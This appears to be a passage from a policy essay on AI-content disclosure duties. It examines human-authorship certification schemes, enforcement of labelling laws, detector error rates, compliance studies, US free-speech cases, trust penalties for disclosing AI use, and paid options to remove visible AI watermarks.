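Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version with the Guild in March 2026. According to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, authors sign a declaration that they did not use generative AI to produce the work, but they may use it for spelling, grammar, brainstorming and research. Hemery (2026), an author with registered books, calls AI "the Personal Assistant I could never afford" and sometimes asks it for a second opinion on an idea. Readers who take "Human Authored" to mean "made without AI" would be mistaken about these books.

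The scheme covers books published from 2020 onwards. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books within six months. The Writers' Union of Canada opened a similar scheme to its almost 3,000 members in late November.

These organisations regard certification, the best-known alternative to a general duty, as a stopgap rather than a substitute for a duty on others. The Guild has campaigned since 2023 for laws requiring disclosure of AI-generated content. Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, said that "the onus should be on tech companies and online retailers" to label such content, according to the Australian Society of Authors.

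### Taking the author's word

Neither organisation reads the manuscripts. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. Instead it verifies each author's identity, gives every title a registration number that the public can look up, and charges non-members $10 a title. It also limits authors to ten titles a year without special permission, which would hinder someone publishing a machine-written book every week.

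An author who registers an AI-written book breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may have defrauded buyers. The Guild threatens legal action and significant damages. It rejects the criticism that this is an honour system by pointing out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that a book is original. The comparison is partly fair, but a publisher can demand its advance back, and its editors have worked on the book for months. The Guild has a form, reports from the public and at least one member of staff to watch for misuse, and it expects enforcement costs to run easily into six figures.

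The British scheme checks less. The Society confirms within 24 to 48 hours that the applicant is a paying member and leaves the author to judge whether the book qualifies, according to The Blog Herald's *The Society of Authors just launched a label* (2026). The article concludes that the Society can pursue people who print the logo without registering, but has no equivalent remedy against an author who registers and lies. That probably overstates the gap, since a false declaration in a signed licence would ordinarily be a breach of contract. The larger problem is that the Society is unlikely to discover that a declaration is false.

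John Degen, who helped set up the Canadian scheme, objects to this criticism in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026). He says critics demand absolute proof, and he dislikes the practice of running other people's books through AI detectors to catch them out. He has a point about detectors, but asking for some evidence is more reasonable, because a dishonest author can sign the form as easily as an honest one.

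Books By People, a second British scheme, has stricter requirements. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported at its launch that the company certifies publishers through human evaluation, text analysis and a review of their editorial process. For each title, it looks at accounts of how the author wrote the book, the history of the manuscript and an analysis of its "signature", according to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*. Years of drafts with an editor's comments are better evidence than a declaration, though a chatbot can also produce plausible early drafts. The company says the UK's Intellectual Property Office approved its regulations, but that approval covers the rules for using the mark and doesn't guarantee that the company can recognise AI writing.

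### Books without the mark

Certification puts the burden on the wrong people, because authors who have never used a chatbot must register, sign and perhaps pay, while sellers of machine-written books do nothing. Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, is enthusiastic about the logo but worries that readers will suspect the author's older books, which are ineligible because they came out before 2020. The Society answers that a missing logo does not imply the use of AI.

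What readers can infer from a missing mark depends on how many human authors certify their work. Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 new books and AI wrote 100. If 90 human authors certify, AI wrote about 11% of the uncertified books, barely more than its 10% share of all the books, so a missing mark means almost nothing. If 800 certify, AI wrote half of the uncertified books, and the remaining 100 human authors come under serious suspicion. A missing mark is therefore informative only when certification is nearly compulsory for honest writers, including those who can't afford it or object to it on principle.

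In work published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove quality cheaply, the best ones do so, then the next best, until buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. No regulator has to compel disclosure. The result depends on proof that a liar cannot copy, and a signed declaration does not meet that condition, though a digitally signed photograph comes closer.

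### The column and the certificate

Certification would do little for the columnist whose name the magazine used. The Guild certifies only books, although it plans to add articles, so the columnist's genuine work would carry no mark and readers would not notice its absence from the fake articles. Book authors have slightly more protection. Whoever sold the books that appeared under Jane Friedman's name in 2023 would have struggled to pass an identity check as Friedman, but could have sold them without the logo. The columnist's main protection is the existing law on false attribution and passing off, which opponents of a general duty already rely on.

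A false certificate would supply a claimant, which the law otherwise lacks when subscribers publish AI text under their own names. If the subscriber expanded the column into a book, had AI write every chapter and registered it as "Human Authored", the Guild could sue over its own mark without waiting for the courts to accept "human-made" as a protected description in passing off. But the subscriber risks this only by claiming a certificate that nobody required. If the subscriber leaves the logo off, the book looks like most honest books, which don't carry it either, and a reader who wants to pay for human writing cannot tell them apart.

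## Which duties can be enforced

Disclosure laws change behaviour mainly when people who leave off the label expect to be caught, and how likely that is depends on which party the law binds. Similarly, an author who puts a "Human Authored" logo on a book written by a chatbot takes a small risk, because somebody would have to discover the lie, prove it and sue.

### Four steps to a penalty

To punish a missing disclosure, an enforcer has to notice the content, prove that AI made it, find the party who owed the disclosure and impose a penalty large enough to deter violations.

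A disclosure duty is hard to enforce at almost every step when the rent-control column appears under the subscriber's own name. Nobody has a reason to complain. If an editor is suspicious, a detector gives only a probability, which the subscriber can blame on a grammar checker. The magazine knows whom it paid, unless the subscriber gave a false name. A regulator with a small staff also has more important work than pursuing one subscriber over one column.

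A duty on the app company avoids most of these problems. An inspector can open an account, ask for a column and run the result through the company's detector. The inspector already knows that AI wrote the text. Inspectors can test platforms in much the same way by uploading marked files.

Such a test shows only that the system marks its output in ordinary use. Someone may still be able to remove the mark, and there is no company to test when a user runs an open-weight model at home.

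Dates can also make a breach harder to prove. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains that the EU does not require labels on pictures, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026, while for text the publication date counts. An advertiser with an unlabelled deep fake can claim to have made it before that date. To disprove this, a regulator would need the project files or a mark that records when the deep fake was made.

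| | Developer | Deployer | User | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the breach | An inspector generates a sample and checks it for a mark | A reader, rival or employee has to become suspicious | The same, among far more posts | An inspector uploads a marked file and looks for a label |
| Proving that AI was used | Certain, because the inspector made the sample | Watermark, detector, invoices or internal records | Watermark or detector; drafts and chat records if a court orders them | Certain for test files, much harder for unmarked posts |
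| Finding the responsible party | The name on the product; nobody, for a model run at home | The masthead or company register, unless the site is anonymous | Often only an account name | A known company |
| Imposing a penalty that deters | Fines can follow turnover | Fines, and damage to reputation | Small fines or a closed account | Fines can follow turnover, but few laws require labels |

### When hiding pays

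The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. On that view, hiding AI use is profitable when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subscriber earns an extra $20 on a column by hiding their use of the chatbot, and that the fine is $1,000. Because $20 is 2% of $1,000, the subscriber profits on average unless at least 2% of offenders are caught and fined.

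The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities of the four steps. Suppose someone notices 10% of undisclosed columns, and the enforcer can prove half of those cases, finds the writer in 80% of the cases it can prove, and fines half of the writers it finds. These figures, which are also invented and rather optimistic about enforcement, give a 2% chance of punishment. If people notice only 1% of the columns, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the fine has to reach $10,000 to cancel a $20 gain. Few courts would fine a freelancer that much for an unlabelled column, and most freelancers couldn't pay it.

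False accusations weaken deterrence further. If an honest writer runs a 0.5% risk of the same fine, honesty reduces the expected penalty by $15, less than the $20 gain from hiding.

The calculation is very different for a developer. Suppose marking its output would cost it $1 million a year in lost subscriptions. If an inspector tests the product every year, the inspector will almost certainly detect a violation, and a fine slightly above $1 million removes the incentive to leave the output unmarked.

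Becker's approach leaves out conscience, habit and embarrassment. A magazine that readers catch hiding its use of AI may lose more from the bad publicity than from any fine, and many people obey rules that nobody enforces. Researchers have begun to measure how many people follow AI disclosure rules without enforcement.

### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. No general American law required the newspapers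 to disclose AI use, so the audit measures how far they follow a professional norm.

The detector's errors make little difference to that result. Pangram's maker, Pangram Labs, reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news, while an independent test put the figure at 0.08%. The independent test deserves more weight, partly because Pangram Labs is among the affiliations listed on the audit. Russell and colleagues also checked 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged five (0.10%). Even at that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be human-written.

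The same error rate matters much more where AI use is rare. The audit also covered 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, of which Pangram flagged just under 1%. At an error rate of 0.10%, about one in ten of those flags would be a false alarm. That is tolerable in a survey, but not when an editor confronts a columnist over a flag.

### Journals and conferences

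Most authors seem to ignore academic journals' rules on disclosing AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI writing tools, nearly always one requiring disclosure. From the wording of 5.2 million papers, they estimated that the share of AI-written text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use in the methods or acknowledgements.

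The disclosure rate was rising, and reached 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimated that by then about forty papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That ratio overstates the number of breaches, because the method estimates AI use across a group of papers and cannot distinguish light polishing from drafting. Some journals had also only just adopted their policies, and a few collect the declaration in a submission form that readers never see. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for a gap of forty to one.

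*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found much the same in a single medical journal. A detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, but only a small number included the acknowledgement that the journal requires. The detector was unreliable, though. It flagged only 40% of the papers that mentioned using a language model, and in some months before generative AI became popular it flagged as many as 2.2% of papers.

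People disclose AI use far more often when asked directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched engineering articles for explicit statements that an AI tool had been used on the text. It found none from 2015 to 2022, but 1.1% of articles included one in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most of these articles came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript.

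The highest disclosure rates come from computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers they examined from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Neither conference enforced its policy strictly. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let authors answer in a checklist. Computer scientists are probably more willing than other scholars to admit using AI, so a history journal that added the same section would probably see a lower rate.

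Many of these statements are uninformative. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, which the researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought rarely needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the same researchers thought most in need of disclosure. Ninety-five submissions contained an identical statement taking full responsibility for the text, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. An enforcer who checks only whether a statement exists would count all 95 papers as compliant.

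### Political campaigns

About half of American states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections, so political campaigns are the closest thing to a test of a legal duty to disclose. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found only one website that disclosed AI content. They also checked 505 posts whose images a detector had flagged as AI, and none carried a disclosure from the campaign or from X.

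Most of this nondisclosure was probably legal, because nearly all the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote. The laws also seem to have had little effect on how much AI campaigns used, since candidates overall used as much in states with a law as in states without one. Federal candidates used slightly less where a law applied, but the researchers warn that this does not show that the law was the cause.

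The evidence on images is weaker than it appears from the count of 505 posts. The researchers used a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4-mini, to detect AI images and tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-generated. It missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there than in the test, but many of the 505 posts may still have shown ordinary photographs.

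Spending records are another way to find out who uses AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates whose finance reports listed payments for AI tools, and the detectors had found no AI content from 48% of them. This does not necessarily mean the detectors failed, since most of the tools were for contacting voters or logistics. An invoice can help an investigator by showing that a campaign bought an image generator, but it does not show which pictures the campaign made with it, and free tools leave no invoice.

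### A detector as a witness

An auditor can tolerate a few errors, but a regulator accusing one person has to be right about that person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce a disclosure requirement without a way to verify disclosures, and that no method reliably distinguishes AI text from human text after it is written. It cites research in which widely used detectors classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

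That objection is too strong for the best current detectors, because an error rate of 0.1% is very different from one above 50%. But a detector that rarely flags human writing can still miss a lot of AI-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sampled 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated, and Pangram classified 58 (55%) as highly likely to be AI. People may have written or thoroughly edited some of the other 47.

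Suppose a regulator scans 100,000 articles, 10,000 of them AI-written without disclosure, with a detector that catches 55% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The regulator will catch 5,500 offenders and accuse 90 honest writers. Anyone flagged is very probably guilty, but a fair procedure still has to give those 90 people a way to clear their names, which takes staff.

Comparing one detector with another does not establish which is right. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 American news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Its benchmark was Pangram 4.1, which labelled 188 of the articles as AI. The test therefore measures agreement with Pangram. Where the detectors disagree, someone still has to find out how the journalist wrote the article.

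The text itself sometimes contains better evidence. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found invented or false claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Such errors could help a regulator test a publisher's claim to the EU's editorial exception. A made-up quotation is stronger evidence than any detector score that nobody reviewed an article, because the regulator can ask the person quoted whether they said it.

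### Regulators and their penalties

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety rules, are mainly responsible for enforcement. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists their powers, which include monitoring systems remotely, reading a provider's documentation and source code, and imposing penalties. When one company makes both the model and the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office supervises the duty to mark output. A five-person company whose writing app runs on another company's model answers to a national authority, as do most magazines.

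Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name those authorities, but many were still unnamed when the duties were about to begin. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 states had named both of the authorities that the Act requires, 12 were partway there, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named none. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list. The total in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, seems to contradict these counts. It probably includes existing regulators of insurance, data protection and other sectors, few of which have ever checked an image for a watermark.

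The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover is large enough to worry developers. But small firms face the lower of the two figures, and EU law generally treats a self-employed person as a small firm. A freelancer with a turnover of €40,000 could therefore be fined at most €1,200, close to the fine in the invented example. Jarovsky reports that the EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

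California's original 2024 act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A developer that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million in daily penalties alone, which could close a small company but would barely affect the largest ones. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, so enforcement does not depend on one office having time.

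China relies on the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and can order platforms to act. The labelling measures set no fine of their own and leave punishment to existing laws. In February 2026 the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This is the only large-scale enforcement of a labelling duty on people who post, and it depends on the state's power to have accounts closed without first winning a court case. The announcement gave no error rate, so the number of people wrongly punished is unknown.

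No fine under the EU's transparency rules or California's act appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is little evidence of whether the rules work, because the EU's duties are only four months old and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. The American election laws are older, but Gueorguieva and colleagues note a lack of litigation under them, so it is unclear which uses of AI they cover.

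The first European investigations may well concern companies that have not signed the industry code, such as Amazon and xAI. Faegre Drinker expects authorities to send them more requests for information and to ask for detailed comparisons between their measures and the code's. Authorities can still investigate whether companies that signed the code do what they promised.

### A victim with a reason to sue

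The columnist whose name the magazine used needs none of these measures. Columnists can prove their case without a detector by saying that they did not write the piece, and they keep any damages, so they have a reason to pursue it. Section 84 gave claimants these advantages decades before ChatGPT, and losing to Clark cost the *Evening Standard* about £250,000 in legal bills.

When subscribers put their own names on AI text, enforcement depends on someone else having a reason to act. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but a reader gains nothing by complaining. The EU has also added the Act to the list of laws under which approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people. Such lawsuits work much better against a website publishing thousands of unlabelled articles than against a single column.

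Legislators could reward people for finding breaches. Under California's Proposition 65, private plaintiffs keep a quarter of the civil penalties they win over missing chemical warnings. This produces a lot of enforcement, but it also encourages businesses to post warnings they may not need, because a sign costs less than a lawsuit. A similar reward for finding unlabelled AI text would encourage people to run detectors on text indiscriminately and send demands to anyone flagged, including honest writers. It would be safer to offer the reward only for breaches by developers, which a complainant can prove by repeating the test.

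### Compelled speech in the United States

In the United States, a disclosure law must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. The leading case on AI is *Kohls v Bonta*. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a parody in July 2024 in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her presidential campaign. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parody only with a label. Kohls sued the day the governor signed it.

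The label on a video had to be at least as large as the largest other text in it, which on Kohls's video would have filled the screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, holding that it restricted political speech because of its content and went much further than necessary. He left in place only a requirement, which he considered reasonable, to announce at intervals that an audio recording was manipulated. In August 2025 he struck the law down. He also found AB 2655, the companion statute on platforms, pre-empted by Section 230.

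A smaller label might have been more likely to survive in court. California seems to have wanted a notice that viewers could not miss, with good reason, as *Clark* illustrates, but the larger a compulsory notice is, the more of the speaker's own message it displaces. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporate spending on elections, the Supreme Court also upheld, by eight votes to one, a rule that political adverts must name who is responsible for them. Under that precedent, a short AI notice required only on paid adverts would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

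Commercial disclosures face an easier test. In *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer's advert, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. New York's rule on synthetic performers in adverts fits that description well. A developer's duty to record in a file which system made it, and when, fits too, because it requires only facts about a product, not an opinion. An invisible mark leaves the user's picture looking the same, so the objection that defeated the label requirement for Kohls's video doesn't apply.

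Developers could cite two cases in response. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to notices about abortion that California required in pregnancy centres, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social networks report how they define hate speech and disinformation. But both laws made organisations address bitterly disputed subjects, and the name and version of an image generator are not disputed in that way. A text watermark is more open to challenge because it changes which words the model picks, so a developer could argue that the state is editing its output. California's act does not cover text, so its courts may not have to decide that question soon.

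Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is anybody's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. If other courts agree, developers will find disclosure rules harder to challenge, but a subscriber who publishes the words will still be a speaker with full constitutional protection.

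State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify those that force developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A duty on developers is easier to defend in court than a duty on users, but developers have the money to challenge it.

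## How paying users avoid disclosure

Developers have a constitutional reason to resist visible labels, and also a commercial one. Some customers will pay to remove the labels, largely because audiences tend to think less of people who admit to using AI.

### The price of admitting it

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, designers, managers and investment funds, some of whom had disclosed using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who had disclosed it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

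Trust fell even when the discloser explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. People who liked technology penalised disclosers too, though less. The penalty also remained when disclosure was compulsory, so a rule that binds every user still leaves honest users looking worse than people who did the work themselves, whereas a rule that binds every developer stops honest companies from losing customers to rivals.

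Trust falls further when a third party exposes AI use than when the user discloses it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann argue that the threat of exposure can therefore make people comply, if an organisation enforces its policy strictly with tools such as AI detectors. If disclosing loses a designer 20% of a client's trust and exposure would destroy all of it, hiding still loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. At the 2% chance of punishment in the earlier deterrence example, hiding loses far less trust on average for a single job. With a regular client, the chance of at least one exposure passes 20% after a dozen jobs, so a freelancer has more reason to be candid with that client than with a magazine that buys one column.

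In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment with short scenarios to find out why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Disclosure made people's way of working seem less typical, which made them seem less committed and less authentic. The researchers warn that this loss of trust can "incentivize concealment" and penalize those who comply, even when their work is just as good.

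The audiences who impose this penalty also want disclosure. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 people read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work, from someone called JT. They told each reader that JT had written it alone, used AI to refine it, or left it entirely to AI. Readers found the messages involving AI less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful, but they also considered it important to disclose AI use. The experiment probably overstates what a writer gains by hiding AI use, because readers of the human version were explicitly told that JT had used no AI. Someone who hides AI use often says nothing, and silence may earn less trust than that assurance.

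The penalty for creative writing looks smaller. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Disclosing AI lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average, even when the text was identical. Describing the work as a human-AI collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. Models and attitudes have changed since 2024, so the figure may be out of date.

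For news, the effect of disclosure may depend on how detailed it is. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people political and lifestyle articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed version, though both versions led readers to check sources more often. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect from the one-line notice. If the result holds, the most informative disclosures lose publishers the most trust and subscriptions, which is a problem for a policy like OpenAI's that asks authors to explain the AI's role in a foreword.

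Disclosure seems to harm the author more than it weakens the argument. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) attributed public policy arguments to an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody, and found that the AI label did not make them less persuasive. A propagandist may therefore lose little by labelling, but a freelancer who depends on an editor's trust could lose a lot.

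Some results favour disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a study of research abstracts in which readers speculated about who had written the text when there was no disclosure, while disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers found abstracts written by a person and edited by AI the clearest. If readers come to suspect AI everywhere, admitting to light editing could start to benefit writers. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some do not disclose because they consider their AI use appropriate or normal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising has helped in some cases and hurt in others, but notes that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

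### Fewer likes

Labels can also reduce a creator's audience. For *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed almost 700 people Instagram profiles whose pictures were labeled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports that for emotional posts, such as an influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the "AI-generated" label and 24 points lower with "AI-enhanced". For informative posts, such as product explanations, the gaps were 27 and 13 points.

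Showing the "AI-enhanced" label only after people saw an emotional post reduced the loss by about 13 points, but the same delay did not help fully AI-generated posts. Creators of AI-enhanced posts therefore gain from disclosing late, which conflicts with the EU's requirement to inform people when they first encounter the content.

The loss on a real platform appears to be much smaller. Carney, Riveros and Tully ran eight experiments and analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that they examined 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts and that disclosed AI posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes. The researchers attribute this to a weaker bond with the creator, partly because viewers assume the creator made less effort, and not to doubts about quality. The loss disappeared when viewers thought the AI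 tool took effort to use.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Its sample was far smaller, so it could have missed a gap of 7%. Viewers also have to notice a label before it can put them off. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels.

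Creators who hide their AI use avoid the label's penalty and may also benefit slightly when others disclose. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested Instagram-style posts in Germany and found that seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones look slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the label's effect on labelled images.

Ambiguous labels might be worse for a creator than clear ones. *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling* (Gong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people, in which ambiguous labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did.

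### Selling output without the logo

Google first offered video without a visible mark as a benefit of Ultra, its most expensive plan. On 30 May 2025 it began putting a visible mark on videos from Veo, its video generator. It exempted videos that Ultra subscribers made in Flow, its film-making tool, according to *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025). Ultra cost $249.99 a month, according to Business Today (2025), which described the mark as subtle and easy to miss. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan still got the mark. Videos on every plan carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

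In November 2025 Google extended the exemption to pictures when it launched its Nano Banana Pro image model. PhoneArena's *Google upgrades their image creation with Nano Banana Pro* reports that Google removed the small "Gemini sparkle" from Ultra subscribers' images because professionals needed unmarked images.

In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from Ultra subscribers that their videos still had visible marks, although they had paid for a plan without them. Someone replying on Google's forum suggested that the system might have failed to verify their subscriptions, and that users in the EU and UK might see marks on any plan because of the AI Act. The second explanation is doubtful because the Act requires developers to add machine-readable marks, not visible ones, its transparency duties would not apply for almost five months, and the UK is not in the EU.

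On 14 August 2026 Google announced a setting that lets users turn off the visible mark on images, videos and music they create in Gemini and Flow, and said it would come to Google Search later. Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) had reported that Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of Gemini, asked users for complaints, and that removing the mark was among the ten most requested changes. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* quotes Woodward calling the setting a balance "between creative control and safety". SynthID and signed metadata remain in every file, and the setting affects only content that users make after changing it.

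The setting seems to cover free accounts. Roboin Blog's *No external tools needed* (2026) presents it as free, and Woodward's announcement, as Thurrott quotes it, excludes only countries where the law requires visible marks. Google did not list those countries. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* reports that, according to Flow's support page, Google applies visible marks automatically in India, South Korea and Vietnam. But Thairath Online reports that Ultra subscribers in those three countries can still turn the mark off. If so, the option is hard to reconcile with India's rules, which require generation tools to label their output whatever the customer pays.

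OpenAI took a similar approach with its video generator, Sora. *Sora is here* (2024) announced visible watermarks "by default", but subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download videos without them. Sora 2 was stricter at first, as *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on 30 September, promised a visible watermark on all output "at launch".

OpenAI's watermark on Sora videos lasted less than two weeks for some customers. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* reports that around 11 October the watermark disappeared from videos that Pro subscribers had generated from text, including old ones. Videos generated from images kept it, as did all videos on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI had not announced the change when the blog reported it. The company withdrew Sora in April 2026.

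Smaller video companies had already made unmarked videos a standard feature of paid plans. In 2025 Runway, Luma and Pika put visible marks on videos from their free plans and sold paid plans without them. Like the stamp on a trial version of editing software, the mark advertised the company and gave customers a reason to upgrade.

Customers who want to remove such a mark do not necessarily want to deceive anyone. *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, accepts the invisible watermark but complains that the visible one rules out every use "from an instagram post to a feature film". *SORA*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says a visible watermark makes customers feel they have paid for a "crippled" product. An advertising agency can remove Google's logo and still disclose the AI in a caption. It is unknown how many customers do this, but that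 number matters more than how many remove the logo.

People can also remove marks after generation, whatever plan they are on.

### Article 9 and the customer's promise

Article 9 of China's 2025 labelling measures lets a service supply output without a visible label if the user asks. The service must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. It must also keep logs, including a record of who received the content, for at least six months. The content must still carry a hidden mark, and users must still declare AI content when they post it.

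Article 9 therefore moves the duty to provide a visible label from the developer to a customer the regulator can trace. Suppose the subscriber in the rent-control example asks a Chinese writing app for an unlabelled column and posts it without a declaration. The app company's logs can show who requested the text, and identifying that person is one of the hardest parts of enforcing a duty on users. But the regulator first has to connect the post to that app, which is hard once the text has lost its metadata.

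The transfer works less well if the subscriber sends the column to a magazine. The subscriber knows that AI wrote it, but the magazine is the one that posts it and may not know. The user agreement could still hold the subscriber responsible, but that would not inform the magazine's readers.

The logs also threaten anonymity, because every service that uses Article 9 holds a list of people who asked for unlabelled content. In a country that punishes political dissent, that list could endanger the people on it.

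California's original act required less of users who declined its optional visible label. They did not have to sign anything or accept any duty to viewers, and the developer did not have to record their decision. Less than two months after the requirement to offer the label took effect, the state repealed it.

In the EU, developers have no duty to add a visible label, so they have none to transfer to users. Professional users must label their deep fakes whatever their contract with the developer says. When Google charged $249.99 a month for video without a visible mark, most buyers were presumably professionals, so most of the people who could get unmarked video had a legal duty to label it.

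With the August setting, even a hobbyist with a free account can make a realistic video of a flood that never happened, turn off the sparkle and post it. Under the Commission's guidelines, neither Google nor the hobbyist has to give viewers a visible notice. Viewers will get one only if the platform reads the hidden mark or the hobbyist chooses to tell them.

Removing a visible mark can fairly be called evasion when the person removing it has a duty to disclose and does not. An agency that turns off Google's mark and publishes a synthetic celebrity without a notice breaks EU law, and the option to turn off the mark made that easier. The hobbyist with the flood video has no such duty, so is not evading one. Lawmakers who want viewers of such videos to see a notice would have to extend the user's duty, require platforms to add the notice, or forbid developers to remove the mark.

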